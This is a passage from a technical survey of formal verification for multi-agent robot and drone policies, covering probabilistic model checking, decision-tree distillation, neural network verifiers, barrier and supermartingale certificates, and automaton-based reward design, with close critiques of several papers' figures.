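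One of Gross's properties is that player 2 in tic-tac-toe marks three cells of a line in the order a, b, c. With e for "the first cell is empty", the printed formula is ((e U a) U b) U c, and Storm returns probability 1. The formula does not test the order, because it can also be true when player 2 marks c first and a last. Marks stay on the board, so if the first cell is empty until player 2 takes it, e U a holds at every step. If player 2 also marks b at any time, (e U a) U b holds at every step too, and the whole formula reduces to F c. A probability of 1 therefore shows only that player 2 completes the line. To test the order, Gross would need ((¬b) U a) ∧ ((¬c) U b).

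If the reachable chain is still too large and the robots are interchangeable, merging states that differ only by swapping robots can shrink it. This *symmetry reduction* cuts the ten billion joint positions of five robots on 100 cells to about 92 million. The robots must run the same network and the formula must treat them alike, so the method does not apply to robots with separate goals.

*Pairwise decomposition* checks for collisions with ten two-robot models instead of one five-robot model. Every collision involves a pair of robots, so the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities for all pairs. A similar sum over individual robots bounds the probability that F g1 ∧ … ∧ F g5 fails, but checking F(g1 ∧ … ∧ g5) requires tracking all five positions at once. A pair's behaviour also depends on the robots outside its model, so the modeller has to decide how those robots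 behave.

*Abstraction* merges many states into one. In early work on learning teams, El Mqirmi and colleagues verify a small abstract model first and train the robots afterwards. Cameras along the robots' routes have a detection probability on one passage of between 0.07 and 0.21. The abstract game replaces single moves with longer actions, such as whole trips between rooms, and assumes the highest detection probabilities for safety constraints and the lowest for performance. Storm selects the abstract joint policies that meet requirements such as robot 1 getting caught with probability below 0.15. The robots then train behind a *shield*, a program that blocks every action outside the chosen abstract policy and gives a penalty of −1. El Mqirmi and colleagues expect that the trained robots will no longer need the shield, but the check on the abstract game does not establish that, so the guarantee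 depends on leaving it on.

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, developed a similar approach and extended it to cases where the initial model is inaccurate or the environment changes. In those cases, the original constraints may guarantee nothing about the real task.

Tensor methods avoid listing the joint states. For eight agents with 1,000 states each, a table of satisfaction probabilities would have 10^24 entries. If the agents move independently, the probability of each way of satisfying the formula is a product with one factor per agent, so eight lists of 1,000 numbers can store it. *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees* adds up such products. In its test, two drones have 30 steps to reach their zones in a given order, and each coordinate of each drone counts as one agent.

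| Method | Joint cells | Memory | Time | Certified lower bound | Success in 2,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor tree | 170 billion | 87 MB | 130 seconds | 0.414 | 45% |
| Joint table of probability bounds | 160,000 | 17 GB | 46.8 hours | 0.027 | 56% |

The controller that performed better in simulation has a much weaker certificate because its grid is too coarse to support a stronger one. The tensor method can express collision avoidance only crudely, by keeping the agents in separate regions, and the number of products can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The method designs its own controllers, but its bound holds for any policy in which each agent acts only on its own state and the automaton's state, so it could in principle cover trained networks of that kind. The bound does not cover a policy in which one robot observes the other and gives way.

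### Drone policies turned into decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal replace the networks before checking anything. In their main experiment, five drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three fixed targets, and each drone sends one of 128 messages to the drones within a distance of 8. A chain built by querying the networks could in principle handle this decentralised communication if its state included the messages, although Farooq and Iqbal argue that it cannot. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the drones' recurrent networks carry vectors of real numbers from step to step, and including these in the state would make the number of states unmanageable.

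*Distillation* means training a simpler model to imitate a network. Farooq and Iqbal train one decision tree per drone on 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes. Each tree contains about 1,800 tests, such as whether the nearest target is within some distance, and chooses an action by following a series of them. The trees' *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which they choose the same action as the network, is 97.9 per cent on 20,000 new decisions. Fidelity is only 78.2 per cent when the trees can test just the drones' 14 raw sensor values, so the higher figure depends largely on 50 hand-designed features.

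A program then translates the trees into PRISM. Every test must use whole-number arithmetic, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". Where a branch of the tree is not always right, the model takes the predicted action with probability equal to the branch's measured accuracy, and a random other action the rest of the time. PRISM checks for collisions between one pair of drones at a time, while the remaining drones follow average behaviour that Farooq and Iqbal estimate from another 1,000 episodes.

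The whole check takes 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. Farooq and Iqbal fit the formula 3.8 · N^2.9 minutes to these times, but as printed it gives 404 minutes for five drones, so it can't be used to estimate times for larger teams.

The model satisfies 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. It fails the requirement to capture all targets within 200 steps and the requirement to divide the drones into roles, which it meets with a probability of 68.8 per cent instead of the required 75. Two of the satisfied properties, C3 and L6, hold as printed almost regardless of what the drones do. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six properties.

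| Property | Required (%) | Tree model (%) | Networks (%) | Difference (points) | 95% half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Boundary violation | at most 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Separation always kept | at least 95 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | at least 95 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets captured | at least 50 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 4.4 | 0.98 |
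| Coordinated capture | at least 75 | 82.4 | 86.1 | 3.7 | 0.68 |

Full capture and coordinated capture transfer much worse than safety. Farooq and Iqbal attribute this to where the trees and networks disagree. Of these disagreements, 68 per cent occur where a drone has at least three neighbours in range, and only 7 per cent occur close to another drone. The networks' own success rate is also unclear. Farooq and Iqbal report a task success rate of 73.8 per cent for the networks, and the reward defines mission success as capturing all targets, yet the networks capture all targets in only 48.2 per cent of the 10,000 episodes.

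The method works less well for drones that send continuous signals. PRISM needs a finite set of messages, so Farooq and Iqbal sort the signals into 128 clusters. For two communication methods that use continuous signals, fidelity falls to 86.3 and 84.7 per cent, the models satisfy 14 and 13 properties, and the check takes about three hours. The drones' task success is only two to four points lower. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the gap to the finite encoding, so the lower property counts are weak evidence that these drones behave worse.

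### How much the drone results guarantee

Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify an abstraction and do not claim provably conservative bounds. They do, however, prove one bound that links the trees to the networks. If a tree disagrees with its network on a fraction ε of decisions, the probability of a bad event over H steps can rise by at most H · ε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the bound is 4.2. They point out that this gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1.

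The bound is weaker for a team because any of the five drones can deviate, which gives 200 × 5 × 0.021 = 21. With a verified collision probability of 0.3 per cent, the bound guarantees that the networks stay below the 1 per cent limit only if the trees disagree with them in at most one of about 143,000 decisions. A test set of 20,000 decisions is too small to confirm such a rate, even if it contains no disagreements.

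Farooq and Iqbal also compare the tree model with the 10,000 episodes, and write that the differences for the safety properties all lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. In their table, however, all six differences exceed the intervals' half-widths. Rounding could explain the small excess for collisions, but the difference for full capture is more than four half-widths, so the tree model and the networks have measurably different satisfaction probabilities.

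In all six cases the tree model does worse than the networks, so these errors are conservative. The method does not guarantee this for the other 12 properties.

For collisions, the simulation is stronger evidence than the model it is meant to support. Collisions occurred in about 20 of 10,000 episodes, or 0.2 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.3 per cent. This puts the networks below the 1 per cent limit without any tree or PRISM model. The trees are more useful for diagnosis, because an engineer can see which tests lead to a collision. Flying the drones with the trees instead of the networks would remove the mismatch between the two, but the drones would capture fewer targets.

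The treatment of the other drones also introduces error. Farooq and Iqbal put the calibration error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs of seven drones. Adding the verified 0.41 per cent gives a total of up to 2.09 per cent, although they write that the total stays well below 1 per cent. With five drones, the total can also exceed 1 per cent, at 0.3 + 10 × 0.08 = 1.1 per cent.

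The figure of 0.08 is the change in the overall collision probability when Farooq and Iqbal use half the calibration episodes, not an error bound. Counting it once for every pair probably exaggerates the error, since no pair has a collision probability above 0.042 per cent. But repeating an estimate with less data cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as leaving out something the drones react to.

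The calibration may also cover fewer contexts than it appears to. It sorts each drone's situation into contexts, and Farooq and Iqbal report that the episodes reached 44 of 48. They calculate the 48 as 4 × 4 regions × 4 neighbour levels × 3 distance bins, but that product is 192. If the grid of regions is as printed, the episodes reached 23 per cent of the contexts, not 92 per cent, and smoothing had to fill in the rest. The best evidence for the decomposition comes from the three-drone case, where PRISM could also check the joint model. The sum over pairs gives 0.12 per cent, and the joint model gives 0.10 per cent.

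Farooq and Iqbal propose replacing the estimated probabilities with 99 per cent confidence intervals and having PRISM compute the worst case within them. They expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, a collision bound of about 0.8 per cent and a running time two to three times as long. Those widths are too optimistic. A typical context has 87 samples, and the exact method they name gives an interval at least 0.059 wide even if all the samples agree. Somewhat wider intervals could push the bound over the limit, which is only 0.2 points above the expected value. They also propose verifying contracts between drones, for example that a drone sends an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9 when another is within distance 3. PRISM could then check each drone on the assumption that the others keep their contracts.

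Farooq and Iqbal note that the results hold for starting positions drawn uniformly at random, so clustered or adversarial starts need a new check. They add that information passing through more than two drones may get lost in the model. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03 per cent per pair the sum is 1.35 per cent, which is above the limit even if every pair is safe. They therefore suggest checking nearby drones as groups once a team has more than seven or eight members. They also recommend monitoring the drones in operation.

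The grid model misses some dangerous encounters. It defines a collision as two drones occupying the same cell, so it doesn't count one when two neighbours swap cells in a single step, even though real drones would meet halfway. Farooq and Iqbal suggest dividing continuous positions and velocities into cells. They expect this to produce 10 to 100 times as many states, which would mean up to a billion for seven drones.

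## Proving properties of neural controllers in continuous space

Positions and velocities are real numbers, so a finite model has to divide their ranges into cells, and every extra coordinate multiplies the number of cells. Other methods keep the space continuous and reason about infinitely many states. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify methods for verifying learned policies by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, how strong it is, and whether it covers one decision ("step-wise") or a whole trajectory ("multi-step"). Temporal formulas concern whole trajectories, but only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step.

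### What a network verifier proves

A network verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. It either proves that f(x) lies outside Y for every x in X or finds a counterexample. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every lidar reading within a noise bound of the expected one, and the robot must not choose "forward" for any of them. A proof covers infinitely many readings, which testing cannot do.

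Many of these networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and otherwise output 0. If we fix which neurons are active, the network is linear and easy to check. But three hidden layers of 128 neurons allow up to 2^384 combinations of active neurons, a number with 116 digits.

Many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can never occur, but exact checking is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. It is NP-hard because ReLU neurons can compute logical operations. On inputs of 0 and 1, 1 − x computes "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and a few more neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any given Boolean formula can be satisfied, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

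Faster verifiers compute bounds on the output instead. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives an output between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 halves the bounds, and further splits tighten them more.

If the bounds do not overlap Y, the network is safe on X. If they lie entirely inside Y, every input in X is unsafe. If they partly overlap Y, the result is inconclusive, but the network would pass under the survey's formal definition, in which only bounds entirely inside Y count as a violation.

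Some tools try to find every unsafe input, which helps engineers decide where to retrain. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

None of these results can establish F g2. Suppose a verifier proves that robot 2's network always commands "drive towards the goal". That proof still holds if a wall blocks the path and the robot never arrives. Proving that every step brings the robot closer to the goal is not enough either. If each step halves the robot's distance to a point one metre short of the goal, the robot keeps getting closer but never arrives.

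### Following a set of states through the loop

*Reachability analysis* combines the network with a model of how the robot moves. Let x be robot 2's position on a line, in metres from the centre of its goal. At each step the controller commands a movement u = −0.5x, and a disturbance w of at most 0.1 metres in either direction is added:

x′ = x + u + w = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If the robot can start anywhere between −3 and 3 metres, it is within 1.6 metres of the centre after one step, and within 0.9, 0.55 and 0.375 metres after the next three. The goal region extends 0.5 metres from the centre, so every trajectory satisfies F≤4 g2. If the set of possible states at some step lies wholly inside the goal region, every trajectory has visited the goal by that step. If none of these sets up to step T contains a collision, G≤T ¬c holds.

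These sets are exact because the controller is simple. For a neural network, the analysis has to use larger sets that are easier to compute, and the excess tends to accumulate. Manganaris and colleagues describe early methods that bounded the network's output and passed the bounds to a separate tool for the robot's motion. Here, that approach puts x between −3 and 3 and u between −1.5 and 1.5, which loses the information that u always points towards the centre. Adding these ranges and the disturbance gives ±4.6, and the next step gives ±7, although the real range shrinks.

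The tool Sherlock avoids this problem by approximating the network itself with a polynomial and an error bound. With u = −0.5x plus a small error, the terms in x partly cancel and the range shrinks as it should.

The shape of the sets also matters. Suppose a robot's motion rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees at each step, and the analysis replaces the result with the smallest upright box around it before computing the next step. Each step rotates the previous box instead of the original square, so each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the square, although the true set of states has not grown. This spurious growth is called the *wrapping effect*, and more flexible shapes reduce it.

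Reachability analysis can also handle some richer formulas. In 2023 work described in the robotics survey, Hashemi and colleagues built a network that maps each starting state to the STL robustness of the resulting trajectory. An ordinary network verifier can then search for starting states with negative robustness. But according to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that propagate sets need accurate, deterministic models and have mostly worked only in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

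### Barrier and ranking functions

A certificate is a function over states whose conditions concern single steps but imply a property of the whole trajectory, so a proof that uses one is not limited to a finite horizon.

| Formula | Certificate | Conditions, for every permitted disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬unsafe | Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 at every start; B > 0 at every unsafe state; a step from B ≤ 0 always leads to B ≤ 0 |
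| F goal | Ranking function V | V ≥ 0; until the goal is reached, every step lowers V by at least some fixed ε > 0 |
| F G goal | Both, for a set A inside the goal | No step leaves A; until A is reached, every step lowers V by at least ε |

The barrier works by induction, since no step can take the system from B ≤ 0 to an unsafe state. The ranking function works because V cannot fall below 0, so the system reaches its goal within V(x₀)/ε steps of starting at x₀.

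For the controller above, take V = |x| and let A be the interval |x| ≤ 0.25. The next position satisfies |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1. Outside A, |x| falls by at least 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.025 per step. Inside A, the next position is at most 0.225 from the centre, so the robot stays in A. Since A lies inside the goal region, F G g2 holds from every start and for every sequence of disturbances, which no recorded episode could have shown.

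The certificate's time bound can be very loose. From x = 3, it guarantees arrival in A within (3 − 0.25)/0.025 = 110 steps, although the robot never takes more than six.

The ranking argument requires a fixed ε. The robot cannot leave the smaller interval |x| ≤ 0.2 either, and outside it every step brings the robot closer. But if the disturbance is always 0.1, a robot that starts at 3 approaches 0.2 without reaching it, so persistence in this interval is false. The ranking argument fails here because the decrease per step tends to zero.

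Now suppose the controller is a network that only approximates −0.5x. If a network verifier proves that its error is at most 0.02 metres for every x between −3 and 3, |x| still falls by at least 0.005 per step outside A, and a robot in A stays within 0.245 metres of x = 0. The robot never leaves the range that the verifier checked. The error bound covers only single steps of the controller, but combined with a ranking function and a model of the motion, it proves persistence.

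Ordering constraints can be proved the same way once the monitor's state is part of the system's state. For (¬d) U s, a barrier function shows that the monitor never enters "violated", and a ranking function shows that robot 1 eventually reaches the switch.

Finding a certificate is harder for realistic systems. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on sampled states. The verifier, often an SMT solver, searches the whole region for a state that violates them. Any such state is added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none.

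The second step is essential because a network can satisfy the conditions on every training sample and violate them at points between them. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model as the learner to propose a certificate for stability or safety, which an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean then checks. In all these methods, failure to find a certificate does not show that the policy violates the formula.

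### Random disturbances

The result for persistence changes if the disturbance is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, instead of bounded. From anywhere in the goal region, the robot now has at least about a six in ten million chance of leaving at the next step. F G g2 therefore has probability 0 and G F g2 has probability 1, as for the robot that leaves its goal once in a thousand steps.

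Certificates for random systems are usually *supermartingales*, quantities whose expected next value is at most their current value. For the recurrence claim, |x| is again a valid certificate because its expected value falls by at least 0.17 metres per step outside the goal region, even though a single step can raise it.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, apply the idea to neural policies that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ. The collision-free arrival formula (¬c) U (g1 ∧ g2) has this form. Their starting point is a non-negative function V with three conditions:

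- V is at most 1 at every start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value falls by at least a fixed ε per step.

For ρ = 0.99, V would have to rise from 1 to 100 before the system could become unsafe. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 100 with probability at most 1/100. V also decreases steadily in expectation, which rules out wandering forever, so the system reaches the target if V never reaches 100.

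The verifier checks these conditions at grid points and covers the space between the points by bounding how steeply the functions can change. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to reach a million, so it may be extremely steep and need a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to reach 13.8. They also compute tighter bounds on steepness. Their policies and certificates each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

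| System | Highest probability verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Four systems with two state variables | 99.9999% | 42–175 seconds |
| Triple integrator, three variables | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot, three variables | 99.99% | 400 seconds |
| One system with four variables | 99.99% | within 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 runs |

Two robots moving in a plane have four position coordinates, or eight variables if their velocities matter. With 100 grid points per variable, going from four variables to eight raises the number of points from 100 million to ten quadrillion. The verifier can refine the grid only where necessary, but these results suggest that even small teams are still too large to verify.

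The loop also changes the policy as it trains the certificate, so the final guarantee covers the retrained network. Someone who wants to verify an existing joint policy may not want to deploy that network.

Run times from different papers are hard to compare. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and temporal specifications. The benchmarks in their comparison test how single decisions respond to sensor noise. Badings and colleagues had to implement their own version of the earlier method to compare the two on the same hardware.

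### From reach-avoid to full LTL

*Streett supermartingales* extend certificates to every LTL formula. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, define them for a pair of state sets A and B and the requirement that, if the system visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. Within a set of states that the system never leaves, the certificate W ≥ 0 has to behave as follows:

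- In A but outside B, its expected value falls by at least ε.
- Outside both sets, its expected value does not rise.
- In B, it may rise by any finite amount.

For G F p, A contains all states and B contains those where p is true. For F G p, A contains the states where p is false and B is empty, so W has to fall whenever p is false and can never rise on average. The controller with bounded disturbances meets these conditions with W = |x| outside the interval of 0.25 metres and W = 0 inside it. Other LTL formulas need an automaton with one or more such pairs, and a certificate for each pair on the product of the system and the automaton. Together, the certificates prove that the formula holds with probability 1.

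Abate and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning can produce such a function. If the reward is suitable and the policy reaches the rewarded states within a bounded expected time, 1/(1 − γ) minus the policy's value function is a valid certificate. Many algorithms already estimate a value function during training, so using it could replace a separate search for a certificate. They have tested this approach only on a finite grid world.

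Approximation errors could be a problem in larger systems. Suppose a robot is certain to reach its goal in 1,000 steps and then stays there, earning a reward of 1 for each step in the goal. With γ = 0.99, the certificate takes values up to 100 but falls by only about 0.00004 at the first step. A trained value network with errors larger than this may fail the check even if the policy is perfect.

A requirement such as "persistence with probability at least 0.95" needs a quantitative certificate. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety part, which bounds the probability of leaving a region, with a liveness part, which shows that the automaton accepts if the system stays in that region. The paper's example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, moves by a random amount between −2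 and 1 at each step, and freezes if it passes 100. The certificate proves that the walk returns to x ≤ 0 infinitely often with probability at least 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995 per cent.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) covers the same class of formulas using Streett automata. It proves that certificates exist that get arbitrarily close to the true probability, but the proof does not give a way to find them. Henzinger and colleagues' search algorithm requires a polynomial controller, which excludes ordinary neural networks. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) also searches for certificates of polynomial programs.

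*Closure certificates*, functions over pairs of states that constrain which states can follow which, are an alternative that does extend to neural networks. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work that trains a neural network as a closure certificate for a system with unknown dynamics. The search is larger because a system with three variables needs a function of six. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) includes a persistence example of that size. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) notes that ranking functions are simpler because they take a single state, and uses several functions together instead of one.

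### When each robot is safe alone

Marzari and colleagues define verifying a cooperative team as checking each agent separately. The team violates its requirement if any agent's network can produce an output in the unsafe set Y. They write that this allows parallel analysis without added conservatism, but also ask when such checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

To rule out collisions, the unsafe set has to contain pairs of actions, because two actions can each be safe alone but cause a collision together. Suppose two robots face each other in a corridor with their centres two metres apart, and they collide if that distance falls below one metre. Each network commands a step of 0.6 metres forward. If only one robot moves, 1.4 metres remain and there is no collision. If both move, 0.8 metres remain and they collide. Adding the step to Y, the set of unsafe actions for a single robot,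 would catch the collision, but it would also forbid the step when the other robot is waiting.

The robots can still share a certificate without a joint check of their networks. Let B = 1 − gap, where the gap is the distance between them in metres, and let each robot use at most half of the free space:

forward step ≤ (gap − 1)/2.

If both robots obey this rule, the gap cannot fall below one metre, so B stays at or below 0. At a distance of two metres, each may move 0.5 metres. A network verifier can check the rule for each robot separately, for instance over all gaps between 1 and 10 metres. If all robots run the same network, one proof covers every pair, although a robot with several neighbours must obey the rule towards each of them. The rule needs an extra margin for sensor errors, because two robots that both overestimate the gap can together move farther than the free space allows.

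The rule is an *assume-guarantee contract*, because each robot guarantees its own behaviour assuming that its neighbours guarantee theirs. This reasoning is not circular for safety, because if both robots have kept the contract up to the present step, the state is safe, and the network proofs show that both keep it at the next step.

Eventual visitation does not decompose as easily. Two robots that stand one metre apart and wait for each other keep the contract forever but never reach their goals. Proving that each robot arrives if the other moves away does not show that either arrives. The proofs need an order, so that each relies only on earlier ones. In the building with the switch, one ranking function could show that robot 1 reaches the switch regardless of what robot 2 does. A second could show that robot 2 gets through while robot 1 stays at the switch, and a third that robot 1 reaches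 its goal afterwards.

Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have used contracts for multi-agent systems, but not yet to learn or verify policies at the scale that practical robots need. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* finds a similar gap for certificates learned from data, which mostly cover single systems with few variables and do not carry over directly to large networks of interacting systems.

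### Policies with memory

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises its past observations. The network's action depends on both this state and the current observation, so a verifier has to consider every hidden state that some real history can produce. Marzari and colleagues call these the *feasible* hidden states.

This set has no simple description. Suppose a robot's memory contains two numbers that are always equal in practice, each between −1 and 1, and the robot drives into the doorway too early only if they differ. A verifier that allows every pair of values in that range reports a violation that can never happen. Ruling it out requires proving that the two numbers stay equal, and this equality is itself an invariant of the whole loop.

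In a team, a robot's feasible hidden states also depend on its partners, because their movements determine what it observes. Replacing robot 2's policy can put robot 1's memory into a state it never reached before, even if robot 1's network is unchanged. A proof about robot 1 therefore has to cover the new partner's behaviour or be repeated.

Memory also adds variables to the state. If two robots each carry 128 hidden numbers, the joint state includes 256 variables in addition to the robots' positions, whereas the largest system Badings and colleagues tested had four variables. Existing methods either reduce the memory to finitely many states or propagate sets through the network and a known model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues warn that the number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the horizon.

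## Training on the formula and checking the result

A recurrent network's memory is hard to verify because nobody chose what it stores. An agent can instead observe the state of the formula's automaton, which has only a few possible values, each with a known meaning. The automaton can also supply the reward, so that the policy is trained directly on the formula. Adalat and colleagues trained most of their joint policies this way. Such training makes a policy more likely to satisfy the formula, but the score it maximises is often not the probability of satisfaction.

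### Giving the agents a memory

Robot 1 starts in the middle cell of a three-cell corridor, with the switch on its left and its goal on its right. It has three moves in which to reach the switch and then the goal, so it must go left from the middle cell at first and right when it returns. A policy that depends only on the robot's position uses the same probabilities both times. If it goes left from the middle cell with probability p, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A policy that also takes into account whether the robot has reached the switch can succeed every time.

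In the training game of Adalat and colleagues, a state consists of the state of the environment, the automaton state for each agent's formula, and the number of steps elapsed. The state includes the step count because the episode ends, so the right action can depend on how many steps remain. For example, a robot with two steps left may need to take a risk that it should avoid with fifty left.

A recurrent network could in principle learn to remember the switch by itself. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in two-agent grid worlds. None of their recurrent policies exceeded a success probability of 0.5, while the best policies that were given the current automata exceeded 0.8.

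The automaton then becomes part of the deployed policy, so the robot has to run both the labelling function and the automaton while it operates. A wrong label therefore changes what the robot does, as well as whether its behaviour is judged to satisfy the formula. A model checker also has to include the automaton's state in the joint state. This doesn't enlarge the state space if it checks the same formula, because the product already contains that automaton.

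### How discounting changes the objective

Without discounting, a reward of 1 for acceptance at the end of an episode averages to the satisfaction probability. With a discount factor γ below 1, an episode that succeeds at step T contributes only γ^T, so the score also depends on speed. Two policies for reaching a goal show the effect:

| Policy | Arrives at step | Probability of arriving | Score, γ = 0.99 | Score, γ = 0.99975 |
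|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 150 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Hasty | 20 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

With γ = 0.99, training prefers the policy that fails half the time. The careful policy wins only if γ is above about 0.9955.

This reversal requires episodes that stop early. If every episode runs for exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's score by γ^H and leaves the ranking unchanged. For episodes that may stop at any step up to H, Adalat and colleagues prove that

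γ^H · Pr ≤ expected return ≤ Pr,

where Pr is the satisfaction probability. For H = 200 and γ = 0.99, γ^H is 0.13. A policy with a score of 0.20 could therefore have any satisfaction probability from 0.20 to 1, so a discounted learning curve says little about whether the policy meets a threshold.

One remedy is to set γ to 1, which is safe when episodes have limited length because the return stays finite. The other is to choose γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H), which keeps the gap between score and probability at or below ξ. With ξ = 0.05 and H = 200 steps, γ must be at least about 0.99975. The policy with the highest score then has a satisfaction probability within 0.05 of the best achievable, although training may not find that policy.

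Discounting also makes a joint policy look more stable than it is. In episodes of exactly 200 steps with γ = 0.99, a deviation that raises an agent's discounted return by 0.01 could raise its satisfaction probability by about 0.075.

### Rewarding the margin

A reward for acceptance is sparse. If two robots each have to visit two places in order, they receive no reward until they have made all four visits, and an untrained team may never do so. STL robustness provides a reward at every step, because it shows whether a robot is getting closer to satisfying the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues object that robustness typically depends on the past, such as how close a robot has come to its goal so far, while standard algorithms need a reward that depends on the current state. They keep the automaton and soften its labels instead, so that a robot near the edge of its goal counts as partly inside.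 A differentiable simulator can then compute how each action affects the reward. The resulting policy still has to be checked with the original labels.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, build their reward from robustness. A temporal behaviour tree has STL formulas at its leaves and combines them with operators for sequences, alternatives and "at least M of these tasks". At each step, the agent earns the change in the whole tree's robustness. They add two terms for cases in which this change is uninformative:

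- After a safety violation, the worst value so far may stay the same whatever the agent does, so a penalty applies at every further unsafe step.
- When several tasks run in parallel, the score depends on only one of them, so progress on the others earns a separate reward.

Over an episode, the changes in robustness add up to the final robustness minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. Maximising the return therefore maximises the expected final robustness minus any safety penalties. If all transitions are deterministic and a trajectory with a positive score exists from almost every start, a policy that maximises the return satisfies the specification with probability 1.

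This is no longer true when outcomes are random, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out. Robot 2's goal region, for example, has a radius of 0.5 metres. A bold policy stops at the exact centre in 60 per cent of episodes and one centimetre outside the region in the rest, so its average robustness is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.296. A cautious policy always stops 0.1 metres inside the edge and scores 0.1. Training to maximise average robustness therefore favours the bold policy, although the cautious one never fails.

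They also prove that the satisfaction probability is at least the average score divided by the highest possible score. In this example the bound is 0.59 for the bold policy, close to the true probability of 0.6, but only 0.2 for the cautious policy, which succeeds every time. A high average score is therefore useful evidence that a policy satisfies the specification, but a low one may only mean that the policy satisfies it by a small margin.

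### Almanac and its convergence guarantee

Recurrence and persistence have no final step at which to give a reward. Almanac, a 2021 algorithm by Hammond and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 at every visit to an accepting state of a Büchi automaton and discounts only at those visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trajectory with infinitely many visits has a return of 100, however long the gaps between them, while one that stops after 50 visits has a return of 39.5.

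The discount still has to be close enough to 1. A policy that visits forever with probability 0.3 and otherwise never visits scores 30, so it would lose to a policy that always makes 50 visits and then stops. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable discount exists, but their proof does not give its value for an unknown game.

Steps without a discount create another difficulty. On a loop of such steps without rewards, the equations require only that all states have the same value, so any number solves them, as with the dead ends in model checking. An early overestimate on the loop could therefore persist forever. Almanac avoids this by updating a state's value only after a reward occurs or the run reaches a state with value 0.

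As training continues indefinitely, the joint policy is guaranteed to converge to an optimum of the weighted satisfaction probabilities, up to an approximation error. If each robot adjusts only its own policy, this optimum may be local. For example, two robots that meet in room A with probability 0.6 may keep meeting there even though they could meet in room B with probability 0.9, because neither gains by switching rooms alone. To reach the global optimum, every robot has to store a policy for the whole team and draw the same joint actions from a shared random seed.

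The theorem also relies on assumptions that deep-learning projects rarely meet or check. The states and actions must be finite. The policies may be neural networks, but the value functions must be linear in fixed features. Under every policy, the chain must be able to get from any product state to any other. Taken literally, this condition excludes G ¬c, because no step leads out of the automaton's "violated" state. Almanac's random episode restarts during training do lead back to the start, but the condition concerns the chain that the policy itself induces.

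Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on random games with up to five agents and one or two formulas. After 5,000 episodes of training, they used PRISM to compute each policy's exact satisfaction probabilities and compared them with the best achievable. They have results for 75 combinations of game size, team size and number of formulas. The error averages 0.21 across these combinations and ranges from 0.01 to 0.54, with some of the largest errors in games with only two states. The theorem places no limit on the error after 5,000 episodes, so these results don't contradict it.

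### Teams that receive a new formula at run time

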